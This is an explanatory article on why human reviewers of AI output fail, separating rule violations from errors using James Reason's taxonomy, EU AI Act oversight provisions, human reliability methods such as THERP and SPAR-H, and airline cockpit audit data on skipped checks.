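# Rule violations and errors in human oversight of AI outputs

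## What separates a rule violation from an error when a person checks AI output?

In human oversight of AI, a person supervises an AI system and can usually stop it or change what it does. Commonly, the person must approve the system's draft of a letter, a diagnosis or a piece of code before it takes effect. This check can fail because the person looks at the draft and misses a fault, or because they approve it without looking. Researchers who study accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power call an unintended failure an error, and a deliberate departure from a known rule a violation.

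In a hypothetical hospital, an AI tool drafts the letters that patients take to their family doctors. Hospital policy requires a doctor to compare every dose in the draft with the patient's medication chart before signing. One draft lists a dose of 5 milligrams instead of the 0.5 milligrams on the chart, and the doctor signs it.

The same letter could have gone out for several reasons. Perhaps she compared the two documents but read the 5 as 0.5 because she expected 0.5. Perhaps a phone call interrupted her and she resumed one line too low. She may have thought the policy asked her to check each dose against the usual adult range, which 5 milligrams falls within. She may have known the policy and signed without opening the chart, as everyone on the ward now does. Or perhaps she had thirty letters waiting and transport due in ten minutes, and nobody could have made thirty comparisons in that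 time.

### Errors, violations and their causes

The standard vocabulary for sorting these cases comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008), he classifies errors by what the person intended. If the actions did not go as planned, the error is a slip (the person does the wrong thing) or a lapse (the person forgets something). If the actions went as planned but the plan was inadequate, the error is a mistake. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who applies the wrong formula when adjusting an antibiotic for a patient with kidney problems has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney disease calls for an adjustment has made a knowledge-based mistake.

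So the doctor who misread the number made a slip, the one who lost her place had a lapse, and the one who used the adult range made a mistake. All three were trying to do the check. According to Reason, people can also miss a defect during an inspection when they are interrupted before reaching it, are tired or hurried, have already spotted another defect close by, or don't expect a problem there. Expectation can even change what people see. Train drivers have occasionally seen a red signal as green because it had always been green at that point. A reviewer whose AI tool is nearly always right works under similar conditions. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, makes these conditions worse.

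None of this covers the doctor who never opened the chart. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of the same book, Reason traces his interest in such cases to the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The operators made one serious slip, undershooting the power level they needed. But just before the explosions, they also deliberately departed from safe operating procedures to finish an electrical test. None of them wanted an explosion. Reason therefore describes violations as usually deliberate but not malevolent, meaning that the person intends to break the rule but not to cause harm.

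He distinguishes four types of violation. A routine violation is a shortcut that has become habit, typically where nobody punishes it or rewards compliance. An optimising violation serves some goal other than the task itself, such as excitement or relief from boredom. A situational violation occurs when working conditions make the rule hard or impossible to follow, as with the thirty letters. An exceptional violation occurs in rare, abnormal circumstances for which training and procedures offer little guidance.

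Community pharmacies are a useful example of all four types of violation because their staff, like reviewers of AI output, spend much of their day checking one document against another. Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, interviewed 24 staff in England and Wales and identified 31 violations. They classed 14 as routine (dispensing from unsigned prescriptions, for example), 8 as situational, 5 as exceptional and 4 as optimising. One situational violation was skipping steps of the accuracy check because of high workload and too few staff. One exceptional violation was supplying an expired controlled drug to a dying patient who needed it urgently. The counts don't show how often each type occurs, because the interviewers asked people to recall occasions when they had broken procedure, and people report what is memorable or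 what they are willing to admit.

One of the interviews shows an error and a violation in the same act. With patients crowding the counter, a pharmacist skipped the full accuracy check and instead held up a box of metformin, a diabetes drug, and asked the patient whether they had had it before. The patient said yes, but the box held 500-milligram tablets instead of 850-milligram ones. Skipping the check was a violation, while mistaking the wrong box for the right one was an error, which the full check might well have caught. Reason argues more generally that a violation often does no damage by itself, and that the harm comes from an error the person makes while breaking the rule.

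Violations and errors often occur together, but Reason separates them because they have different causes. Errors come from the way people process information, through attention, memory and knowledge. Violations come from motives, beliefs, group norms and the quality of the rules. The early evidence came from 520 drivers who rated how often they committed various bad acts at the wheel. Their answers fell into three statistical groups: violations, dangerous errors and fairly harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, but errors did not. These were self-reports, so they reflect how drivers see their own conduct as much as the conduct itself, but a single common cause would not easily produce that pattern.

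A person who commits a violation, unlike one who makes an error, also weighs the shortcut's benefits (time saved, a deadline met) against the harm it might do. The benefits are immediate, while the harm is remote and unlikely. Reason reports a test of this view on 182 operators of a North Sea offshore platform. Four factors accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in violating: whether people expected to violate, whether they saw an opportunity to work another way, how skilled and superior they felt, and how well the job was planned beforehand. A rival model, in which people break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, accounted for 20 per cent. Combining the two models raised the total only to 67 per cent.

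The 64 per cent figure is somewhat suspect because people who expect to violate a rule are forecasting their own behaviour, and that forecast should predict the behaviour whatever its cause. The punishment model's poor performance is harder to explain away, and it is evidence against the idea that people skip checks mainly because nobody is watching.

The distinction is sometimes unclear. A situational violation can also involve a mistake, as when someone breaks a rule in the false belief that it is safe to do so. Reason puts the Chernobyl operators in this class. Habit also makes the distinction less clear, since a doctor who has signed unread letters for a year probably no longer decides to break the policy each time. Reason grants that habitual violations are less deliberate than others, but he still counts them as violations because the person knows the rule and could follow it.

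### Where the rule comes from

A person violates a rule only if the rule exists and they know about it. Reason reports that some petrochemical workers said they had not followed a formal procedure because they did not know it existed. Those workers did not commit a violation in the sense used here. When no rule covers the situation, Reason calls the person's action improvisation, which may turn out well or badly.

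Rules can also be wrong. After the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, emergency procedures required the crew to gather in the accommodation area, which lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who complied died. Some divers ignored the instruction, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and survived. A rule for reviewing AI output can be wrong in a more ordinary way. If the hospital had told its doctors to check drafts only for tone and spelling, they could all have followed the rule and still approved drafts with wrong doses.

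Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the law people most often cite as the source of the rule for checking AI output, does not oblige overseers to read any given output before approving it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

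The fifth paragraph, on remote biometric identification (such as picking a face out of a crowd), comes closest to a checking rule. The deployer, meaning the organisation using the system, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* text also places a duty on the organisation, which must give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

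Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that count as high-risk under the product safety laws in Annex I. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly after that.

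An older law, the EU's data protection regulation, does bear on approving output without reading it. It gives people a right not to be subject to certain solely automated decisions, which creates an incentive to put a person in the process for show. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, describes the worry that such a person merely rubber-stamps the machine's decisions. He notes that European data protection authorities have told organisations to make the oversight meaningful and not a token gesture, so the duty again falls on the organisation. Laux also found little guidance in the draft AI Act on what would make oversight effective, and the consolidated Article 14 still contains no test of whether it is.

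The rule a reviewer breaks is usually a professional duty or an employer's policy. A doctor who signs a letter or a lawyer who files a brief is generally responsible for its contents, whoever or whatever drafted it. Employers' policies vary more. In the pharmacies that Jones and colleagues studied, large chains often worked from central operating procedures and independent shops wrote their own, so the same shortcut could be a violation in one shop and ordinary practice in another. The same will be true of AI review wherever each employer sets its own policy.

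Many checks on AI output are not required by any rule. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with some independence, often show a permission prompt, a request for a person's approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. In many settings, nobody has told the user what to examine before deciding. Someone who clicks "allow" without reading the request has skipped a check, because they approved it without the examination that approval was supposed to rest on. They have committed a violation only if a rule they knew of, such as a company policy to read every command, required them to look. Otherwise, the click is an improvisation in Reason's scheme, and a mistaken one if the command wipes a disk. The measured rate of unread clicks is therefore a rate of skipped checks, and estimating the rate of violations from it requires further evidence about the rules.

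### What a reviewer needs in order to succeed

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The lack of each condition leads to a different failure.

Causal power means that the person can change the system or its effects. A reviewer without it may find a fault but be unable to stop it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of the British exams regulator Ofqual. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. A reviewer who lacks the power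 to stop a fault commits neither an error nor a violation by failing to stop it, though people whose objections change nothing will probably stop looking after a while.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would achieve. People who lack it make mistakes. For example, a doctor checking a letter may not have the patient's chart, or may have it but not know how kidney disease affects the dose. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which includes staying attentive. Slips and lapses happen when self-control fails, and Sterz and colleagues mention two conditions that can undermine it, severe lack of sleep and a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

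A person has fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk while giving other interests due weight. Violations come mainly from lacking such intentions, through low motivation or competing goals, and so does sabotage. Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as jointly sufficient for moral responsibility, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A doctor who could have checked the chart but chose not to is therefore responsible for the outcome, while a doctor who was never given access to the chart by the hospital is not.

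The AI Act covers this last condition, fitting intentions, least. Sterz and colleagues find little direct equivalent in Article 14, although they think the Act's penalties push people towards compliance. Those penalties fall on providers, deployers and other operators, and would affect an employed reviewer only through the employer. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that software designers may also be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good oversight more likely.

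Matching conditions to failures this neatly is partly guesswork. In Sterz and colleagues' table of influences, time pressure weakens causal power and epistemic access but does not affect intentions. The pharmacy staff fit that poorly, because they knew the procedure and deliberately skipped steps when they were short of time. Their circumstances could be blamed rather than their intentions, but then a violation would no longer imply bad intentions. Sterz and colleagues say that parts of the mapping need considerable empirical research.

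### Skip rate, miss rate and reviewer failure rate

Three quantities make it possible to compare the two ways a check fails. All of them concern only the outputs that contain a fault.

- The skip rate, *s*, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer approves without a real check.
- The miss rate, *m*, is the share that still gets through among the faulty outputs the reviewer does check.
- The reviewer failure rate, *F*, is the share of all faulty outputs that the reviewer lets through for either reason.

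Suppose there are *N* faulty outputs. The reviewer skips *sN* of them, and every one of those gets through. That leaves (1 − *s*)*N* for a real check, of which a share *m* gets through, or (1 − *s*)*mN*. Adding the two groups and dividing by *N* gives

*F* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*.

A reviewer stops a fault only by both checking the output and noticing the fault, so the share stopped is 1 − *F* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*). Adding *s* and *m* would overstate *F*, because it would count misses in checks that never took place.

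Suppose the hospital's tool drafts 10,000 letters a year and 2 per cent of them, or 200, contain a wrong dose. Let the skip rate *s* be 0.3 and the miss rate *m* be 0.2 (both figures are made up). The doctors sign 60 of the faulty letters unread, check the other 140 and miss the fault in 28. That means 88 wrong doses go out, so *F* is 88/200, or 0.44. Better training that halved the miss rate would lower *F* to 0.37, while halving the skip rate would lower it to 0.32. If the doctors caught every fault in the letters they checked, *F* would still be 0.3, because they would still sign 30 per cent of the faulty letters unread.

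It is tempting to read *s* as the violation rate and *m* as the error rate, but they do not line up exactly.

| What the doctor did | In Reason's terms | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Compared letter and chart, misread 5 as 0.5 | Slip | *m* |
| Lost her place after a phone call | Lapse | *m* |
| Used the adult range, believing it was the required test | Mistake | *m* |
| Saw the wrong dose, signed to avoid the paperwork of a rejection | Violation | *m* |
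| Forgot that this letter still needed its check | Lapse | *s* |
| Signed unread, as the ward usually does | Routine violation | *s* |
| Signed unread because thirty letters were due in ten minutes | Situational violation | *s* |
| Signed unread in a hospital with no rule about checking | Improvisation | *s* |

Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may leave a bad output in place to avoid the paperwork.

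The split between violations and errors also depends on what counts as a check. A strict auditor might say that the doctor who used the adult range never did the required comparison, and move her letter from the misses (*m*) to the skips (*s*). If the auditor moved 14 of the 28 missed letters, *s* would rise to 0.37 and *m* would fall to about 0.11, but *F* would stay at 0.44. Two studies can therefore report different rates of skipping and missing even when the same share of faults gets through.

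A change in *s* can also change *m*. Suppose the hospital changes its software so that no doctor can sign before opening the chart. Its records then show a doctor opening the chart every time, so the recorded skip rate drops to zero. But if doctors only glance at the 60 faulty letters they used to skip, and a glance catches one fault in ten, then 54 of those letters still go out wrong, along with the 28 from before. *F* is now 0.41.

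## How does human reliability analysis put a number on a failed check?

Human reliability analysis is a branch of engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at defined tasks. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces the field to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. Nuclear engineers adopted it because they calculate the risk of an accident from the chances that individual parts of a plant fail, and leaving out the operators would make the plant look too safe.

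Human reliability analysis estimates the human error probability, the chance that a person fails at one task on one occasion. An analyst breaks a job into steps, gives each step a probability of failure, adjusts those probabilities for conditions such as stress or shortage of time, and combines them. The job of someone reviewing AI output is to stop a faulty output, so the result would estimate the reviewer failure rate, *F*.

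### Event trees and the checker table

Most other methods build on THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980) set it out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the NRC. The final edition followed in 1983, but the values below come from the draft.

An analyst using THERP draws the job as an event tree, a diagram that forks at each step into success and failure. The analyst assigns each branch a probability, multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in failure, and adds the results. The formula *F* = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m* describes an event tree with two forks, one for whether the doctor does the check and one for whether she catches the wrong dose. She can fail by skipping the check, with probability *s*, or by doing it and missing the wrong dose, with probability (1 − *s*)*m*.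 A fuller analysis would split the check into opening the right patient's chart, finding the right drug and comparing the numbers.

The probabilities come from tables. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, a later version of the NRC course, Boring and Gertman (2016) describe how an analyst uses them. The analyst finds the entry that best matches the step and multiplies its probability by a factor of up to 10 for stress, type of task and experience. Finally, the analyst adjusts the result for the effect of earlier steps on this one.

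In THERP, a person who checks someone else's work is a recovery factor, meaning anything that can catch a fault before it does harm. The analyst multiplies the chance of the original fault by the chance that the checker misses it. The hospital's tool gets 2 per cent of its letters wrong. If the doctor misses one wrong dose in ten, the chance that a letter goes out wrong is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, or 20 letters in 10,000.

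One in ten is Swain and Guttmann's own estimate for ordinary checking.

| Kind of check | Chance of missing the error |
|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 |
| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 |
| One-off, such as a supervisor checking a novice | 0.05 |
| Hands-on, with measurements of the checker's own | 0.01 |
| Second checker of the same routine task | 0.50 |

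The ranges around these values are wide, from 0.05 to 0.5 for the routine check with written materials and from 0.10 to 0.9 for the one without.

Much of the difference between the rows comes from what the checker expects. According to Swain and Guttmann, a checker who thinks the operator is reliable expects to find the work correct and often fails to see an error in plain view. An unusual request to check something makes people more alert, and knowing that a novice did the work may do the same. Someone who takes their own measurements is nearly redoing the original job. In the hospital, the closest equivalent would be a doctor who wrote down each dose from the chart before looking at the AI's draft.

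Swain and Guttmann knew of no case in nuclear plants where adding a checker made things worse. People sometimes object that it does, because the first person gets careless once they know that someone will look over their work. On Swain and Guttmann's figures, if the checker misses one error in ten, the first person would have to make ten times as many errors before the check became useless.

### What a second checker adds

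Suppose a pharmacist checks every letter after the doctor, and would miss one wrong dose in ten if working alone. If the two checks were independent, only one wrong dose in a hundred would get past both. But the pharmacist can see the doctor's signature, and may check less carefully because of it. Reliability analysts call this dependence, the degree to which one failure makes the next more likely.

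THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that the second person fails given that the first one did. In the table, *k* is the chance that the second person would fail when working alone. The last two columns apply the equations to the pharmacist, with *k* = 0.1, and to the hospital's 200 faulty letters a year.

| Dependence | Equation | Pharmacist misses what the doctor missed | Faulty letters past both |
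|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.10 | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 0.145 | 3 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 0.23 | 5 |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 0.55 | 11 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers of a routine task, which they round to 0.50 in the checker table. They advise giving no credit for a third checker, because later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work.

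The choice of level matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, and for decades it had very little behind it. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, presented in July, point out that the five equations are all versions of one formula,

*c* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*,

where *c* is the second person's chance of failure after the first has failed and *a* is the degree of dependence. THERP sets *a* to 0, 5, 14.3, 50 and 100 per cent. Yang and Park report that these values had no documented technical basis, and that the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

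Rearranging the formula gives *a* = (*c* − *k*)/(1 − *k*), so researchers can estimate the dependence by counting failures in an experiment. Yang and Park did this with student operators starting up a simulated reactor, taking *k* to be 0.001. For one pair of consecutive actions, two of 15 students failed the first and both also failed the second, which gives an estimated dependence of 100 per cent. For another pair, five of 15 failed the first action and one of those five failed the second, which gives about 20 per cent. The estimates for the eight pairs in their preliminary analysis all fall between those two figures, well above THERP's low and moderate levels.

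These estimates are fragile because each one rests on one or two students who failed both actions. All eight pairs had at least one such student, so the analysis has no pair without dependence. The same student performed both actions in each pair, which differs from one reviewer following another.

An older experiment that Swain and Guttmann describe comes closer. Inspectors in an electronics plant found 45 per cent of the defects on the first inspection and about 15 per cent more on each of the next two. After the sixth inspection they found essentially nothing new. The first inspection therefore missed 55 per cent of the defects, and the second missed 40 of those 55, or 73 per cent. Putting 0.73 and 0.55 into the formula gives a dependence of about 39 per cent, between moderate and high. Part of that may arise because the first inspection removes the easy defects and leaves those that are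 hard for everybody, rather than because inspectors rely on a colleague. Two reviewers of the same AI draft would have this problem even if neither knew what the other had decided.

Second checks are rarely independent in practice. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) cites a hospital study by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses complied with mandatory double-checking over 90 per cent of the time but made truly independent checks in only 1 per cent of drug administrations. Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between mandatory double-checking and medication errors.

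### Shortage of time in SPAR-H and HEART

SPAR-H is a simplified method that the NRC published in 2005. Boring and Gertman explain that its probabilities derive from THERP, but it has only two kinds of task. Diagnosis, such as deciding whether to start a pump, begins with an error probability of 0.01, and action, such as starting the pump, begins at 0.001. The analyst then multiplies this probability by a separate factor for each of eight conditions: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty, and work processes.

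Deciding whether a drafted dose is right is closer to diagnosis. Suppose the doctor has barely adequate time, which SPAR-H puts at about two-thirds of the normal time and gives a factor of 10. Suppose the letter is also moderately complex, which has a factor of 2. The probability that she fails is

0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2,

compared with 0.01 under normal conditions. If the time is inadequate, the analyst sets the probability of failure to 1 and ignores everything else.

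Multiplying like this can produce a probability above 1. Barely adequate time (10), high complexity (5) and extreme stress (5) together give a factor of 250, and 0.01 × 250 is 2.5. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, the SPAR-H worksheet therefore divides the result by a correction term. Here the term is 0.01 × (250 − 1) + 1 = 3.49, which reduces the probability to 0.72.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, introduced by the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams in the 1980s, works in a similar way. The analyst chooses a generic type of task with a starting error probability, then goes through a list of error-producing conditions and judges how far each one applies. Each condition has a maximum factor by which it can multiply the probability. The factor for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors is 11, second only to unfamiliarity with the situation,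 at 17. A routine, highly practised task starts at 0.02, which rises to 0.22 if the shortage of time applies fully. If it half applies, the analyst adds only half of the extra 10 to the factor, and the probability is 0.02 × (1 + 5) = 0.12.

The closeness of 0.2 and 0.22 is little reassurance. Without time pressure, THERP's figure for a routine check with written materials is 0.10 and SPAR-H's figure for a diagnosis is 0.01, so two analysts assessing the same doctor could start with figures that differ by a factor of ten.

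The time factors also do not distinguish a doctor who reads too fast from one who stops reading. For the thirty letters due in ten minutes, an analyst using SPAR-H would set the probability of failing to complete the checks at 1, whether the doctor skimmed the charts or never opened them.

### Do the methods cover violations?

The field's definitions of human error can include deliberate rule violations. One definition in Kelly and Boring's course includes "intentional action or circumvention", and the definition in Boring and Gertman's course excludes only malevolent behaviour. Both cover a doctor who signs letters unread to save time, because she acts intentionally but means no harm.

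Swain and Guttmann give values for checkers that apply only to checks people actually carry out. They give separate estimates for checks and procedures that people don't carry out or carry out badly.

| Failure | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Not starting a required check | 0.001 | 0.0005–0.005 |
| Not following a plant policy when nobody checks | 0.01 | 0.005–0.05 |
| Not using written calibration procedures | 0.05 | 0.01–0.1 |
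| Not using available written maintenance procedures | 0.3 | 0.05–0.9 |
| Not using a checklist properly | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 |

Using a checklist properly means doing each step and ticking it off before starting the next. Some reviewers of the handbook thought 0.5 was too optimistic.

These figures don't settle whether skipping or missing is the bigger problem. If AI reviewers skip checks as rarely as the first row suggests, a miss rate of 0.10 would account for nearly all their failures. If they treat checks the way maintenance workers treat their procedures, *s* is 0.3 and skipping accounts for most failures.

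The estimates do not separate violations from other skipped checks either. A maintenance worker may leave a procedure unused because he forgot it or decided he didn't need it. Swain and Guttmann put much of the blame on procedures so wordy that they bored and offended skilled staff. In one plant, technicians could lose pay for not following the written steps, but they often had the procedure open at the wrong page. The problem eased only after someone cut the excess words from the procedures. That fits Reason's offshore survey, in which the threat of punishment explained relatively little of the rule-breaking.

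Some checks are carried out without verifying anything. Swain and Guttmann describe an assembly plant where an inspector had to look up the correct torque for a bolt in his procedures and then watch the meter while the assembler tightened it. Instead, he asked the assembler for the correct torque. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking back at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. The inspection records would probably have looked perfect, but an analyst who assumed that this inspection caught nine errors in ten would underestimate the chance of failure by a factor of ten.

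In 1995 the reliability analyst E. M. Dougherty asked whether human reliability analysis needs the concept of a violation. There is a reasonable case that it doesn't, because a risk calculation uses the probability that a check fails, regardless of the checker's motives. An analyst could account for shortcuts by raising the error probability.

That works for one person on one occasion, but it fails when the analyst adjusts or combines the numbers. Better training may reduce misreadings without changing a ward's habit of signing letters unread. A habit can also affect several people at once. If the doctor and the pharmacist each skip 30 per cent of their checks independently, both skip the same letter 9 per cent of the time. If they skip because the whole ward stops checking on busy days, that figure could be close to 30 per cent. An analyst who did not know the failures came from a shared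 habit would have no reason to use the higher figure.

In *INTENT*, Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992) tried to estimate probabilities for what they called errors of intention. They found no recorded rates for such errors in a nuclear databank, so they used incident reports to help compile a list of 20. They then asked seven human factors specialists to estimate the probability of each error twice, once with all working conditions at their best and once with all at their worst. Several of the 20 are deliberate rule violations, while others are ordinary misdiagnoses.

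| Departure | Best conditions | Worst conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Quality checkers tolerate a discrepancy | 0.0012 | 0.12 |
| Staff break procedure and reconfigure equipment | 0.00055 | 0.083 |
| Staff circumvent a procedure, minor consequences | 0.00033 | 0.086 |
| Staff circumvent a procedure, potentially catastrophic consequences | 0.00006 | 0.075 |

The analyst rates eleven conditions, including supervision, workload and safety culture, to place a site between the extremes. A site exactly in the middle of the scale gets 0.012 for the quality checkers.

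The last two rows are odd. In good conditions, the specialists thought people were about five times less likely to circumvent a procedure if the result could be catastrophic. In bad conditions, they thought the danger made almost no difference. They may be right about badly run plants, or they may have found it hard to distinguish 0.075 from 0.086 when marking a scale by eye.

The 0.12 for quality checkers describes a checker who finds a discrepancy and tolerates it, so it is not a skip rate for AI reviewers in poor conditions. The equivalent in the hospital is the doctor who saw the wrong dose and signed anyway to avoid the paperwork, and her letter counts towards *m*. INTENT has no specific entry for a checker who never looks. Gertman and colleagues also advised using all their estimates cautiously until field data could replace them.

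A method from the Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, has a decision tree for deliberate violations, which Boring and Gertman reproduce. The analyst asks whether the crew believes the instruction suits the situation, whether following it would do damage, whether there is an obvious alternative, and whether the plant enforces word-for-word compliance. If the crew doubts the instruction, expects damage and sees an alternative, the probability of a violation is 0.5 with strict enforcement and 1 without it. Otherwise it is negligible. The tree describes operators in an emergency who think the manual is about to make things worse, but it fits routine shortcuts badly. Comparing a letter with a chart does no damage, so the tree would give a negligible probability of violation even on a ward where everyone signs letters without reading them.

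### Using these numbers for AI review

Swain and Guttmann wrote that they had "no objective data" on how often checkers in nuclear plants fail. They worked from their own experience in weapons production and from studies of factory inspectors, who found anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent of the defects. Inspectors did worst when defects were rare (1 per cent of items or fewer), when they inspected passively instead of taking an active part in production, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once instead of one or a few well-defined ones.

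Swain and Guttmann thought that checks in nuclear plants were less passive than factory inspection and had clearer targets, which supports a fairly low miss rate. AI review is often passive and its targets are often unclear. The reviewer reads a finished draft, which has few faults if the tool is good, and a fault might be a wrong dose, a missing allergy or an invented test result. On the same evidence, the miss rate could be as high as 0.7, so THERP's 0.10 looks optimistic as a default for this kind of work.

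The checker table also assumes that the checker can see the state of affairs directly, without interpretation. That is true of comparing a dose with a chart, but not of deciding whether a legal argument holds up or whether code is secure, and the table has no entry for such judgments. SPAR-H's value for diagnosis is a closer match, but it describes plant operators and also comes from THERP.

The handbook's estimate for supervisors may transfer better. When an operator has not carried out a specific spoken instruction, Swain and Guttmann put the probability that the supervisor believes he has at 0.90. The figure is high because operators almost always do as they are told, so supervisors seldom check. Someone whose AI agent reports that it has run the tests is in much the same position. A supervisor who doesn't check may not be breaking any rule, so the 0.90 is not a violation rate.

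The evidence behind such estimates has improved somewhat since 1980. Boring and Gertman describe simulator experiments with crews from six nuclear plants. The experiments produced more than 1,000 data points and showed that the chance of not responding in time was strongly related to the time available. The NRC has also compiled human error data from an extensive literature review for a newer method, IDHEAS-G. But a crew responding to an alarm knows that something is wrong, while a reviewer reading an AI draft usually has no such warning.

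The last step in a THERP analysis is to vary the uncertain values within reason and see how much the result changes. For an AI reviewer, *F* rises from about 0.10, with a skip rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 0.10, to 0.79, with the maintenance workers' skip rate of 0.3 and the worst factory inspectors' miss rate of 0.7. The event tree is still a sound way to organise the problem, but a planning figure for AI review has to come from measurements of people reviewing AI output.

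## How often are required checks skipped in cockpits, hospitals and nuclear plants?

Swain and Guttmann's figures for skipped checks are expert estimates. Many airlines have counts, because since the 1990s they have let observers sit in the cockpit and write down what the crew does wrong, deliberately or not. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) traces the practice to 1994, when Delta Air Lines and the University of Texas wanted to know whether pilots applied their training on ordinary flights.

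### Observers in the cockpit

The method is called a line operations safety audit, or LOSA. *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, explains how to run one. A trained observer, usually an active pilot from the same airline, rides in the cockpit's spare seat on a scheduled flight. The observer records the crew's errors, outside threats such as bad weather or a faulty part, and how the crew deals with both. Observers don't grade anyone, and they interrupt only if the flight seems to be in serious and immediate danger. Management and the pilots' representatives sign a letter promising confidentiality and no punishment, and any pilot can turn the observer away.

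Without those promises, pilots may put on what the FAA calls an "angel" performance. Some probably do so even with them, and crews who expect to look bad can decline to be observed, so the counts are more likely to be too low than too high. The observations still reveal problems that official inspections miss. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues describe a fleet whose crews often failed to complete their checklists or even to use them. Neither the airline's own checks nor the regulator's inspections had suggested a problem.

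Robert Helmreich, the psychologist who led the Texas group, reported in *On error management* (2000) that more than half of the errors observers recorded were violations, which he had not expected. The breakdown below comes from an analysis by Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues of about 320 flights at three airlines in 1997 and 1998. They counted an error as having consequences if it led to another error or put the aircraft in an unnecessarily risky state, such as an unstable approach to the runway. The last column is calculated from the other two.

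| Type of error | Share of all errors | Share of this type with consequences | Share of all errors with consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation (running a checklist from memory) | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| Procedural (mistyping an entry in the flight computer) | 29% | 23% | 46% |
| Decision (flying through bad weather unnecessarily) | 6% | 43% | 18% |
| Communication (misunderstanding an altitude clearance) | 6% | 13% | 5% |
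| Proficiency (not knowing how to program the automation) | 5% | 69% | 24% |

Violations were the most common type of error and the least likely to have consequences. Helmreich and colleagues credited the pilots with good judgement about which rules they could safely break.

Judgement may partly explain this, but most skipped checks have no consequences even when the person uses no judgement. In the hypothetical hospital, 2 per cent of the AI's letters contain a wrong dose. If a doctor signed every letter unread, her skip rate would be 1 and every wrong dose would go out, but only 2 per cent of her signatures would let one through. Mistyping an entry in a flight computer, by contrast, creates a fault every time. The 2 per cent for violations is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the crews gave up.

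The 54 per cent is also an average over very different groups. One of the three airlines had 2.5 errors per flight, compared with 0.86 and 1.9 at the others, so it accounted for roughly half of all the errors. It also had by far the fewest threats, so difficult flights don't explain its record. *Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) compared four fleets within a single airline. Violations made up 17 per cent of the errors in one fleet, which had crews of three, and 53 per cent in another, which had crews of two. Both fleets flew conventional aircraft. A third person in the cockpit may make it harder to skip a step, though a comparison of two fleets isn't enough to establish that.

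### Violations in the larger archive

By 2013 the LOSA Collaborative, an organisation that runs these audits, had collected more than 20,000 observations from over 70 airlines. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports the results that James Klinect, the organisation's chief executive, presented. Observers recorded at least one violation on 49 per cent of flights. The most common included omitting altitude callouts, running checklists from memory and continuing to land when the rules required the crew to break off the approach. The first two are failures to do a required check properly, so they resemble a reviewer signing without reading.

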